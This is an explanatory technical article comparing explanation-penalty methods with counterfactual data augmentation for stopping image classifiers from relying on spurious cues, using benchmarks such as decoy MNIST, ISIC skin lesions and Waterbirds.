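# Explanation penalties versus counterfactual augmentation: what the experiments on confounded image benchmarks show

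## What is being compared, and on which datasets?

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or benign and malignant skin lesions. Training uses labelled examples to gradually adjust the network's weights and reduce the prediction loss, a number that is higher when the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Ordinary training is this procedure with nothing added. Papers also call it ERM (empirical risk minimisation) or "vanilla" training.

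The prediction loss depends only on whether the predicted labels are correct, so using any image feature that correlates with the label will lower it, even a feature that has nothing to do with why the label is correct. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) calls such a feature a confounder, meaning a region of the image that correlates with the class without being a cause of it. Statisticians usually use the word more narrowly, for a common cause of two variables. A shorter name for such a feature is "cue".

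A network can learn a confounding cue even when the real evidence is also in the image. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) made 5×5-pixel colour images in two classes, which either of two rules was enough to separate. In one class, the four corner pixels shared a colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours; in the other class, neither was true. Their network consistently learned the corner rule across random initialisations, although the second rule fitted the labels just as well. A confounder is often easier to learn than the real evidence. A network can read the shade of a grey square from a few pixels, but to tell a 7 from a 1 it must relate many strokes to one another. Once the easy cue has brought the training loss near zero, little error remains to drive further learning. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*,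 Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) call this tendency to learn the easier cue simplicity bias.

Developers usually check a trained classifier by measuring its accuracy on images held back from training. They commonly draw those images at random from the same collection, so the cue matches the label as often as it did in training, and a network that relies on the cue scores well. The fault shows only when the images come from a different source. For example, Heo and colleagues cite chest X-ray systems that used hospital tags in the images to diagnose pneumonia and then generalised poorly.

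### Two ways of measuring the damage

In an unconfounded test set, the cue is absent or no longer matches the label. Accuracy on this set measures how well the classifier does when the cue doesn't help.

Worst-group accuracy is a stricter measure. The experimenter divides the test images into groups, computes the accuracy within each, and reports the lowest. The groups are usually the combinations of label and cue. Suppose a test set holds 500 waterbirds and 500 landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear on the matching background (the numbers are invented):

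| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbird on land | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Landbird on water | 25 | 20 | 80.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 965 | 96.5% |

A classifier with an average accuracy of 96.5% can seem sound even though it misclassifies four out of five waterbirds on land, because those 25 images are too few to move the average. On a test set with 250 images in each group, the same classifier's average would drop to about 74%, which still wouldn't show how badly it does on that one group. Worst-group accuracy is 20% in both cases, but an estimate from a group of 25 images is noisy.

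### Two repairs and the mask they share

An explanation here is a map of how much each part of an image contributed to the network's prediction. An explanation penalty adds a term to the loss that grows when this map gives weight to the cue. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of training images with the cue changed but the correct label kept, which weakens the link between the cue and the label.

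Both repairs start from the same human input, a mask that marks the pixels the model should ignore in each image. Ross and colleagues write it as a table of zeros and ones with one entry for every pixel of every image, where a one means the pixel should be irrelevant. A row of zeros leaves an image without a mask, so not every image has to be annotated. In their comparison, Friedrich and colleagues use the marked region either to compute a penalty or to choose which pixels to overwrite in a copy of the image. Because both approaches need the same annotation, the experiments can directly compare how well each uses it.

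Masks have two limits that apply to both methods. A mask marks the pixels the model should not use but not the ones it should, so a network trained to ignore one bad cue may start relying on another that nobody has marked. A mask also works only when the cue occupies pixels of its own. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2020) includes a test called ColorMNIST, in which each digit class has its own colour in training and the colours are inverted at test. The colour is on the strokes that form the digit, so no mask can cover it without also covering the shape. In the benchmarks described below, cue and object are in different places.

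### Decoy digits and decoy clothes

MNIST contains 70,000 images of handwritten digits, each 28×28 pixels, with a standard split of 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. To make decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues put a 4×4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade is 255 − 25y, where y is the digit and 255 is white, so a 0 gets a white square, a 3 gets a light grey one (180) and a 9 gets one that is almost black (30). In the test images, the shade is random.

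The cue is a square that fills 16 of the image's 784 pixels, about 2%, and agrees with the label in every training example. It lowered the test accuracy of the paper's small network, which has two hidden layers, from 96% on plain MNIST to 55% on the decoy version. The program that draws the square sets its position, so the mask needs no manual annotation.

Friedrich and colleagues thought MNIST was overused and too simple, so they made a second version from FashionMNIST, a set of images of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. DecoyFMNIST has the same squares, placed by the same rule, but the clothes are harder to tell apart than the digits. With no squares in any image, their small convolutional network reached 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothes. A repair that brings a confounded network back to 89% on DecoyFMNIST has therefore recovered all the lost accuracy.

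Heo and colleagues changed the digit benchmark much more drastically but kept its name. They wanted a test that would separate the methods, because earlier work had found all the penalties about equally good on the original. In their decoy MNIST, the digit fills half of the image and a colour block that reveals the label fills the other half. The two halves swap places at random, so a network cannot learn to ignore one side. For validation and testing, they gave the block the colour of some other digit.

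Because of that last choice, scores from the two benchmarks are not directly comparable, even though both papers label the column "decoy MNIST". A network that read only the grey square would still be right about one time in ten on the original benchmark, if the random shades come evenly from the ten used in training, while a network that read only the colour block would be wrong every time on Heo and colleagues' version. Heo and colleagues also depart from the usual definition of groups by grouping these images by label alone. This gives ten groups, so their worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the digit the network recognises least well.

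### Skin lesions with coloured patches

The cue in the skin-lesion data was already present in the original images, which come from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Some of them show a brightly coloured patch stuck to the skin beside the lesion. Rieger and colleagues used 21,654 images with a definite diagnosis, 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant. Patches appear in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones.

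Unlike the grey square, the patch is informative mainly when it is present. Every lesion with a patch is benign, but most lesions without one are benign too. By the counts above, malignant lesions make up about 19% of the images without a patch, compared with about 11% of all images. A network that relies on the patch can therefore be expected to produce false alarms, classifying benign lesions without a patch as malignant. Missing a cancer because there is a patch next to it would be a worse error, but the collection contains no images that could test for it.

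Rieger and colleagues made the masks by dividing each picture into segments of similar colour with a standard algorithm (SLIC) and selecting the segments whose average colour was far from that of typical Caucasian skin. Unlike the masks for the decoy digits, these are approximate and could miss a patch close to skin colour. The reference colour also reflects the patients' skin tones. Friedrich and colleagues, who use the 2019 edition of the ISIC data, note that it contains only lighter-skinned Europeans and that results on it do not carry over to other skin tones.

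Both papers report results on test images without patches, which makes the test less confounded but leaves other confounders in place. In what they call a very rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or other measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, since doctors like to record the size of a lesion that worries them. Their networks had learned to use this cue too. Friedrich and colleagues identified dark image corners as another possible cue. The masks cover neither rulers nor dark corners, so a network could stop using patches altogether and gain no accuracy on such a test set because it relied on rulers instead.

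The imbalance between the classes is a further trap. A program that answered "benign" to every one of the 21,654 images would be right 89% of the time and would find no cancer at all. Plain accuracy is a poor guide here, and the studies do not agree on what to put in its place. Heo and colleagues average the accuracies of the two classes, so that each counts equally, and also report the worst group out of three: benign without a patch, benign with a patch, and malignant. (The fourth combination is the empty one.)

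### Leaves and everyday objects

Heo and colleagues add two datasets that appear less often in these comparisons. One contains photographs of plant leaves, either healthy or infected with a leaf-spot disease. Schramowski and colleagues had found in 2020 that standard models used the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the mask covers the background. No photographs from outside the laboratory were available for testing, so Heo and colleagues took ordinary test images and filled the background with one constant colour, the average over the training set. The groups are the two labels. Results on this test set deserve some caution because some forms of counterfactual augmentation also fill in the masked pixels of the training images, and those methods would therefore train on images similar to the test images.

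The other dataset is Salient-Imagenet, which has 52,521 photographs in 232 classes, with masks for both the relevant and the irrelevant regions. Heo and colleagues use about 600 images from six of the classes. Instead of worst-group accuracy, they report relative core sensitivity, which compares how well the network performs with noise outside the relevant region and with noise outside the irrelevant one. A high value means the network depends mainly on the object.

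### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created Waterbirds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs in the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasting them onto scenes from the Places dataset. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land.

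There are 4,795 training images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. The paper's 95% rule implies roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water, 3,500 landbirds on land and 180 landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land are rare both because landbirds far outnumber waterbirds and because most waterbirds are shown on water.

Unlike a grey square, this background cue surrounds the object, varies from picture to picture, and is contradicted by about 240 training images. Those exceptions were not enough to keep the network from relying on backgrounds. With ordinary training, a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer convolutional network) classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but scored only 60.0% on its worst group at test, against an average of 97.3%.

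The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water, so that the rare groups have enough images for a stable estimate. But Sagawa and colleagues weight the four group accuracies by the groups' shares of the training data before averaging them, so the 97.3% average measures performance on data with the confounder intact. A plain average over the same images would be lower, so anyone comparing Waterbirds figures across papers needs to know which average each paper reports.

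Masks take almost no extra work to obtain here as well, because the bird collection includes a pixel-level outline of each bird, and everything outside the outline is background. The original study used these outlines to cut and paste the birds but did not use them in training. Its method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), trains on the group with the highest loss and needs only a group label for each image. Heo and colleagues call their own comparison with group DRO unfair to that method because a group label carries much less information than a mask.

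The validation images, which experimenters use to choose settings such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty, are also balanced in Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues point out that a practitioner would normally take the validation set from the skewed training data, which would make tuning for the worst group harder and noisier. In Heo and colleagues' digits, the validation images already carry the contradicting colour block. In both cases the experimenters could see how the model behaved once the cue had stopped helping while they chose their settings, which someone with only confounded images cannot do.

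## How do the explanation penalties work?

With an explanation penalty, training minimises

> total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss measures how much importance the network's explanation assigns to the masked pixels, and the penalty weight λ sets how much this loss counts relative to the prediction loss. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training. When λ is far too high, the prediction loss hardly matters, and Ross and colleagues found that their network then did no better than random guessing.

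For each batch of training images, the program computes the predictions and explanations, compares the predictions with the labels and the explanations with the masks, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total mismatch. It must therefore calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the explanation, and it must explain every image again on every pass through the data. These requirements rule out some popular explanation methods. LIME, for example, repeatedly hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. On a laptop, Ross and colleagues needed 1.54 seconds for each LIME explanation on decoy MNIST, which comes to more than a day for one pass over 60,000 images. The explanation they used instead took 0.000045 seconds.

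The penalties differ mainly in which explanation they use, and each one leaves some ways of using the cue unpenalised.

### RRR: the slope at each pixel

RRR uses the input gradient, which is the slope of the network's output as one pixel's value changes and all the others stay fixed. A large slope, whether positive or negative, means a slight change to the pixel would noticeably change the prediction. Friedrich and colleagues abbreviate input gradients as "IG", which elsewhere usually stands for integrated gradients, a different method that averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

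For one image, the explanation loss is

> Σ over pixels d of [ m(d) × ∂/∂x(d) ( Σ over classes k of log p(k) ) ]²

where x(d) is the value of pixel d, m(d) is 1 if the mask marks that pixel and 0 if it doesn't, and p(k) is the predicted probability of class k. The program takes the logarithm of each class's probability, adds the logarithms together, and finds the slope of that sum at every pixel. Multiplying by the mask removes the unmasked pixels. Squaring makes positive and negative slopes count alike.

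In a two-class logistic model, for example, let x be the value of the cue, w its weight, and p the predicted probability of the first class. The slope of log p with respect to x is (1 − p)w, and the slope of log(1 − p) is −pw, so their sum is (1 − 2p)w. The penalty is the square of this sum. With w = 2 and p = 0.9, the sum is −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56. At p = 0.5, the two slopes cancel and the penalty is zero.

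The same model also shows why the choice of output matters. The table gives the squared slope for three possible choices, with the cue's weight at 2 throughout:

| Predicted probability p | Sum of log-probabilities (RRR) | Log-probability of the predicted class | Probability itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 2.56 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 3.84 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |

A network that has learned the cue is confident about most of its training images. On those images, a penalty on the slope of the probability itself would be close to zero even though the cue's weight had not changed, while RRR's version approaches w², which is 4 here. Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities because they worked best in practice. Summing over the classes gave them only slightly more stable results than using the predicted class, a much smaller difference than one might expect from the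 table. The difference may be small because the penalty acts from the start of training, before the network is confident about anything.

Because the penalty is zero at p = 0.5, training can lower it by pushing predictions toward 0.5 instead of shrinking the cue's weight. The same cancellation happens with ten classes if each has a probability of one tenth. At a moderate λ, the prediction loss discourages these uniform predictions. At a very high λ, the penalty outweighs that loss, which fits the random guessing that Ross and colleagues saw.

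They also considered the opposite, making the slopes large where the real evidence is, but decided against it because even a relevant pixel should have a small slope when the image is far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the slope ought to be. They chose not to delete the masked pixels because a human's mask may be imprecise. A penalty discourages the network from using those pixels but still lets it do so if they matter enough.

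In the logistic model, the cue has one weight, w, for all images. If the penalty is zero on a single image with p other than 0.5, then w must be zero, and the cue has no effect on any image. This does not hold for a neural network, because its slope varies from one input to another and RRR penalizes it only at the training images. In decoy MNIST, the grey square takes ten shades in training, 25 grey levels apart. A network's response to the shade could be flat at each of these shades and steep in between. Every slope that RRR measures would then be zero, yet the network could still use the square to predict the digit. Heo and colleagues base their analysis of such local penalties on this gap between the slopes at the training images and the network's behaviour elsewhere.

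Training may not produce staircases, and there is no obvious reason the small networks in the early experiments would have formed them. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, suggested penalizing second derivatives as one direction for later work. These penalties would measure how fast the slope changes around a training image, but they too are local.

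### RRR-G: a coarse map from a late layer

In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues kept the form of RRR but replaced the input gradient with Grad-CAM, which explains a prediction using the last convolutional layer. That layer produces a stack of small maps, called channels, each of which responds to some pattern in the image. Grad-CAM first works out how strongly each channel affects the score of the chosen class, by averaging the slope of the score over all positions in the channel. It then adds the channels together with those averages as weights and sets negative values to zero. The result is one heatmap, and the penalty is

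> Σ over positions of [ mask × normalised Grad-CAM map ]²

Normalising puts every map on the same scale, so the penalty depends on where a map is high relative to the rest of it rather than on how large its original values were.

The heatmap can be very coarse. The small network that Friedrich and colleagues used for 28×28 images has two convolutional layers with 5×5 filters, each followed by a pooling step. If pooling halves the width and height of the map, as it usually does, the second convolutional layer produces a map of 8×8 cells. Each cell depends on a 14×14 block of pixels, a quarter of the image. When the program stretches the map back to full size, one cell covers 3.5×3.5 pixels, so a mask over the 4×4 grey square falls almost entirely on the corner cell.

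But four cells depend on pixels in the square, and three of them lie mostly outside the mask. Penalising the corner cell therefore still lets the shade affect the prediction through the other three. It also discourages the network from using any strokes of the digit in the corner cell's 14×14 block.

This matters less with larger images and larger cues. Friedrich and colleagues used VGG16, a standard 16-layer network, for skin images of 650×450 pixels. Its last convolutional layer outputs a map of about 40×28 cells, so a patch 100 pixels across spans about six cells in each direction.

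Grad-CAM has a second weakness that a finer grid does not remove. It uses the last convolutional layer and whatever comes after it, not the earlier layers. Reading its heatmap as a map of the image therefore assumes that each cell mainly carries information from the matching part of the image. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, call this the feature alignment assumption. It commonly holds after ordinary training, but they report that networks easily learn to violate it when the training loss includes the heatmap. The earlier layers can carry information about the cue to cells outside the mask, where the penalty does not apply. The heatmap then looks clean although the network still uses the cue, a failure known as spurious mapping.

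### CDEP: the masked region's part of the score

CDEP, the method of Rieger and colleagues, penalises a contribution to the output instead of a slope. It uses contextual decomposition to express each class's score as the sum of β, which comes from the masked region, and γ, which covers everything else.

The split starts at the image, where β contains the masked pixels and γ contains the rest, and is carried through the network one layer at a time. When a layer only multiplies and adds, the two parts can go through separately, except that the method has to divide the layer's constant term between them. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, is harder because its output depends on the sum of the two parts. The usual convention sets β to what the masked part would have produced alone and γ to the remainder of the output. For example, if β is 3 and γ is −2 at some unit, their sum is 1,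 which ReLU leaves unchanged. The masked part alone would have produced 3, so β stays at 3 and γ at −2. If β were −2 and γ were 3, the output would again be 1, but β would become 0 and γ would become 1.

At the last layer, Rieger and colleagues rescale the scores with a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. CDEP then compares β with a target, which is zero for a coloured patch beside a mole, and adds the absolute difference to the loss. Because β measures a contribution rather than a slope, it can be large even where the network's response is flat, so a network with a staircase-shaped response would not automatically avoid the penalty. The program computes β during the forward pass, so training needs only ordinary backpropagation, whereas RRR has to differentiate a gradient.

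Contextual decomposition can score any group of pixels, and Rieger and colleagues (2020) used this on ColorMNIST, where no mask can isolate the colour cue. A single pixel reveals colour but not shape, so they penalised β for individual pixels drawn at random. With a standard small convolutional network, accuracy on digits with inverted colours rose from 0.2% to 31.0%, still far from solving the task, while RRR stayed at 0.2%.

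It is less certain that CDEP's gains come from penalising the masked region. Friedrich and colleagues tried a mask over a small block in the middle of the top or bottom edge, which contained neither the grey square nor any relevant part of the digit. CDEP improved accuracy on decoy MNIST by 17.8 percentage points with this mask and by 18.2 points with the correct one, so most of the improvement must have some other cause.

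### Penalties based on relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also divides up the score of one class, but it does this by passing the score backwards through the network from the output to the pixels. Each pixel's share is called its relevance. Positive relevance is evidence for the class, and negative relevance is evidence against it. The relevances in each layer should add up to the class score, a rule that *What is relevant in a text document?* calls a layer-wise conservation principle.

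Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In the version called LRP-ε, the rule is

> relevance of input j = Σ over units i of [ w(j,i) × a(j) / (z(i) ± ε) ] × relevance of unit i

where a(j) is the input's value, w(j,i) is its weight, z(i) is the unit's total input, and the small constant ε has the same sign as z(i). Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit, so that z is 4. They receive about three quarters and one quarter of its relevance. Now suppose they contribute 0.03 and −0.02, so that z is only 0.01. Without ε, their shares would be 3 and −2 times the unit's relevance. An ε of 0.01 halves these to 1.5 and −1. It damps the noise from units that barely respond, but some of the relevance disappears along the way.

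Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) turned LRP into a penalty in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* and named the resulting classifier ISNet. Their masks mark the entire background, and the penalty grows with the size of the relevance there, whether positive or negative. Negative relevance has to count because a grey square that lowers the scores of nine digits identifies the tenth just as well as one that raises the tenth digit's score.

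When ε is zero and the network's only non-linear steps are ReLUs, a pixel's relevance is its value multiplied by its slope. This version, called gradient×input, would therefore miss a staircase, just as RRR would. It also gives zero relevance to any pixel with a value of 0, however steep the slope, whereas RRR would penalise the slope. Depending on how the experimenter scales the images, a value of 0 could be black or, after the average is subtracted, a mid-tone.

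To compare the penalties, Bassi and colleagues added a circle, square or triangle to the background of each training image, with the shape indicating the class. They then tested the networks on images where the shape still matched the label, where there was no shape, and where the shape indicated a different class. The scores below are for a VGG-19 network that had to tell three dog breeds apart. They are F1 scores averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect:

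| Training method | Shape matches the label | No shape | Shape indicates another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.926 | 0.419 | 0.071 |
| Grad-CAM penalty (extended GAIN) | 0.935 | 0.445 | 0.100 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.548 | 0.299 |
| Gradient×input penalty | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| LRP-ε penalty (ISNet) | 0.548 | 0.553 | 0.548 |

An ordinary classifier trained without the shapes scored 0.556 on images without them. RRR came close to that in the middle column, so a test set without shapes would have made it look fully repaired. But its score dropped to 0.299 when the shapes were misleading. The Grad-CAM penalty hardly helped, as one would expect if the network had learned a spurious mapping. Extended GAIN is a different method from RRR-G, though, so this result doesn't settle how RRR-G would have done.

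Gradient×input did as well as LRP-ε on the dogs but not on the other two tasks, which used DenseNet121, a 121-layer network. On chest X-rays, gradient×input's score fell from 0.542 with matching shapes to 0.417 with misleading ones, while ISNet scored 0.775 on all three tests. On photographs of faces, gradient×input scored about 0.50 throughout, compared with 0.807 for ISNet. The constant ε therefore seems to matter a lot in deep networks. The ranking is provisional because these figures come from ISNet's developers and the dog test set has only 201 images.

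### RBR and HINT

RBR ("right for the better reasons") adds an influence function to RRR. Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if someone altered or removed one of its training images. RBR uses a simplified form, which measures how a change to a pixel would alter the direction in which that image pushes the network's weights. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the penalty is

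> Σ over pixels of [ mask × influence × input gradient ]²

RBR multiplies the two measures, so its penalty is zero whenever either is zero. A network whose slopes are zero at the training images would therefore have no penalty under RBR, just as under RRR.

The influence term is also hard to interpret. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) note in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that existing estimates poorly predict the effect of actually removing an example and retraining. They also show that an example's influence fades as training continues. RBR may still work as a penalty, but its success would not prove that the training images had influenced the model in the way the formula implies.

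HINT rewards the network for using the right region, an approach that Ross and colleagues rejected, so its mask marks the object instead of the cue. In Friedrich and colleagues' version, the loss is the average squared difference between the normalised Grad-CAM map and this mask. Every pixel of the object has a target of 1, although some parts of an object are surely more informative than others. Friedrich and colleagues point out that such a reward cannot guarantee that the network avoids the cue. However, their formula, taken literally, also sets a target of 0 everywhere else, so it should discourage using the cue. In their tests with the small convolutional network, HINT raised test accuracy on decoy MNIST from 78.9% to 96.6%, but accuracy on DecoyFMNIST was about 58%, the same as with ordinary training.

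Another network can provide a more informative target. In the distillation study, Bassi and colleagues train a student network to reproduce the LRP maps of a teacher that does not rely on the cue. The teacher's maps show how much each part of the image should count, and nobody has to draw a mask. However, the method requires already having an unbiased teacher for the task.

### Each penalty mainly changes its own explanation

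Friedrich and colleagues checked how far each penalty changed explanations other than its own. Their "wrong reason" score is the percentage of masked pixels where the explanation exceeds a threshold, such as its average value over the test set. These are the scores on decoy MNIST, from 2022, with the small convolutional network:

| Training method | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
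| Ordinary training | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |

RRR reduced the input-gradient score to zero but left 13.3% of the masked pixels active in Grad-CAM. RRR-G showed the opposite pattern. Both also lowered the scores they had not trained on. HINT raised the Grad-CAM score on the grey square, even though Grad-CAM is the explanation it trains.

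If a map comes from the same explanation method that the penalty used, its not highlighting the cue is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the cue. Maps can mislead even without a penalty. In one example from Friedrich and colleagues, Grad-CAM does not highlight the grey square for the ordinarily trained network, even though the square had lowered that network's test accuracy by about 20 points. Accuracy on an unconfounded test set is a better check because it doesn't depend on any explanation being right.

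## How does counterfactual augmentation work?

Counterfactual augmentation trains the network on the original images and the altered copies together, without changing the loss function. If the network relies on the cue, it gets many of the copies wrong, and the ordinary prediction loss then pushes it toward other evidence in the image.

### The counterexample procedure

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed CAIPI, the version of counterfactual augmentation that most later comparisons use. CAIPI relies on LIME explanations.

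In each round, the program picks an image, often one the current model classifies with low confidence, and shows a user the predicted label and LIME's map of the parts of the image that most affected the prediction. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, such as the grey square, the user marks that region. The program then makes c copies of the image for each marked region, alters the region in each copy, keeps the label, and retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. With c = 5, an image with two marked regions gives ten copies.

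The explanation only shows the user what to mark. Training never has to differentiate it, so the procedure works with any model and any explanation method, including slow ones such as LIME. Friedrich and colleagues call the method CE, for counterexamples. In their main experiments they skip the dialogue because every training image already has a mask, so they can add the copies from the start.

Teso and Kersting explain why the copies help with a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Suppose the classifier's score is the sum of w₁ times a relevant feature, w₂ times the cue and a constant, and every positive example must score at least 1. Take two copies of one positive example that differ only in the cue, with values of 0.2 and 0.9. If both lie exactly on the margin, both score 1, so 0.7 × w₂ must be zero and the classifier ignores the cue. If the copies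 score well above 1, their scores can differ and w₂ need not be zero. The copies therefore make the classifier less likely to use the cue but do not guarantee that it will ignore it.

The effect of the copies depends on the model. Teso and Kersting tested them on the 5×5 colour images of Ross and colleagues, where either the corner rule or the top-middle rule is enough to classify every image. One of their linear classifiers had a penalty on squared weights, which favours spreading weight over many features. It kept using both rules, and the copies had little effect. Another had a penalty on absolute weights, which favours using few features. Without corrections it relied more on the top-middle rule, but it shifted clearly toward the corner rule when the copies supported it.

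### What the altered region still reveals

The copies can differ a great deal in how much the masked pixels still reveal about the label.

Region noise adds random numbers to the masked pixels but doesn't remove the original cue. In decoy MNIST, the shades for neighbouring digits are 25 grey levels apart. If the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 50 levels, and we ignore the limits at black and white, a network that averages the square's 16 pixels reduces the noise to 12.5 levels. Choosing the nearest shade would then give the right digit about 71% of the time. If the cue filled half of the image, as in the version by Heo and colleagues, averaging its 392 pixels would reduce the noise to about 2.5 levels, and the nearest shade would almost always be right.

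Heo and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. Their model predicts a number y from D cue features, each exactly equal to y, and one relevant feature equal to y plus natural noise with variance 1/K. They add noise with variance 1 to each cue feature. The best-fitting model gives the cue features a combined weight of D/(D + K) and the relevant feature K/(D + K). With K = 10, the cue's share is 9% for one feature, 62% for 16 features and 98% for 392. The proof covers only the noisy copies, and adding the originals, in which the cue is exact, would raise the cue's share further.

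Region replacement overwrites the masked pixels in copies of the training images with random values or a neutral fill, so those pixels carry no information about the label. However, the originals stay in the training set, and the copies may be easy to recognise. On decoy MNIST, a network could learn to use the square when it is plain grey and the digit's strokes when the square is speckled. Friedrich and colleagues' small convolutional network seems mostly not to have done this. In their 2022 experiment, overwriting the squares with random values raised its accuracy on the unconfounded test set by 20 percentage points, recovering all of the lost accuracy.

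Replacement works well only if the mask covers the whole cue. When Friedrich and colleagues masked only the top half of each square, the gain shrank from 20 points to 6.7. Every copy kept its correct label and still showed the original shade in the bottom half of the square, so no training image lacked the cue.

The source of the new pixels matters too. One option Teso and Kersting list is to fill the region with the matching region from another image of the same class. That is harmless if the region varies within a class, but in decoy MNIST every 3 has the same shade of square, so the copy would have the same cue as the original.

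Replacement has a different problem with the skin lesions, because only benign images contain patches. Every overwritten copy is therefore benign, and a recognisable fill becomes another sign of a benign lesion. The copies also add benign images without a patch, which could reduce false alarms if the fill looks like skin. But they never show a patch beside a malignant lesion, so the network can still classify every lesion with a patch as benign without making an error in training. Fixing that would require pasting patches into malignant images.

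A cue swap does the equivalent for digits by replacing the cue with one from another class. For example, a 3 might get the nearly black square of a 9. The masked pixels then indicate the wrong label, and nothing in the square shows whether the image is an original or a copy, so the network cannot distinguish images where the cue is reliable from those where it isn't.

### How often the cue still matches the label

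Suppose there are N original images in ten classes, the cue always matches the label, and the program makes c copies of each image. For each copy, it draws the new cue uniformly from all ten, so one copy in ten gets the correct cue by chance. The cue then matches the label in N + cN/10 of the N + cN images, a share of

> (1 + c/10) / (1 + c)

This is 55% for c = 1 and 25% for c = 5. If only 1% of the images get a single copy, it is still 99%.

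These shares affect training through the prediction loss, which for one image is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. A network that has learned nothing and gives each of ten digits a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.30. The table shows the lowest average loss that a network could reach by using only the square. For region replacement, the calculation assumes that the network can recognise an overwritten square and guesses evenly when it sees one.

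| Copies | Cue matches label after a cue swap | Lowest loss after a cue swap | Lowest loss after region replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| One copy of 1% of the images | 99% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| One copy of every image | 55% | 1.68 | 1.15 |
| Three copies of every image | 32.5% | 2.11 | 1.73 |
| Five copies of every image | 25% | 2.21 | 1.92 |

With copies of only 1% of the images, a network that uses only the square already has a loss close to zero, so training hardly pushes it to use the strokes. With one swapped copy of every image, the square still indicates the right digit 55% of the time, while each of the other nine digits is right 5% of the time. But the network can't get its loss below 1.68 without using the strokes. The copies can therefore be effective even if they don't fully remove the correlation.

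Teso and Kersting tested counterfactual augmentation on FashionMNIST images with decoy squares. After ordinary training, their small fully connected network scored 48% on test images whose squares had random shades. It scored 82% when the training set also included one copy of each image with the square's pixels randomised.

The program could also leave out the correct cue and draw only from the other nine. The share would then be 1/(1 + c), which is 50% for one copy and 10% for nine, the rate expected by chance. With more than nine copies, the square would become evidence against its own digit, and the network could learn to use that instead.

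With two classes, one contradicting copy of each image is enough to balance the data. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) applies a version of this to chest X-rays. The researchers select training images so that a patient's sex predicts pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They then add one generated image for each original, with the proportions reversed. If 90% of the originals follow the pattern, 10% of the generated images do, so the pattern holds in half of the combined data. They need a generative model because sex affects the whole image, so no mask could isolate it.

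### Searching for the most harmful change

Random copies may miss the changes that would expose a network's reliance on the cue. Heo and colleagues therefore train against the worst change that the mask allows:

> total loss = loss on the original + α × highest loss over all changes to the masked pixels of at most κ each

The number α sets how much the altered image counts, and κ is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. The true maximum is usually too hard to compute for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues compare three approximations.

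Avg-Ex adds Gaussian noise to the masked pixels several times and uses the average loss instead of the maximum. This is region noise, and its weakness is that it doesn't remove a cue that covers many pixels.

PGD-Ex uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constructing images that fool a classifier, to search for a harmful change to the masked pixels. At each step, the program computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each of these pixels, moves them in the direction that raises the loss, and trims any change larger than κ. After seven steps, the network trains on the resulting image with the correct label. RRR uses similar gradients, but it only tries to make them small at the original image and doesn't create a new image for training.

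The search matters most when the cue is large. Suppose a network reads the average of 392 masked pixels. Independent noise on each pixel mostly cancels out, shifting the average by about a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. PGD-Ex can move all the pixels in the same direction, which shifts the average by the full κ.

If κ is large enough, the allowed changes include every possible cue swap, but with a small κ the altered cue probably still looks like the original. In Heo and colleagues' 2023 tests on half-image decoy MNIST, a small fully connected network averaged 15.1% accuracy with ordinary training. PGD-Ex reached only 19.1% with κ = 0.1, but 62.5% with κ = 1 and 74.6% with κ = 2. Accuracy fell to 57.0% with κ = 5.

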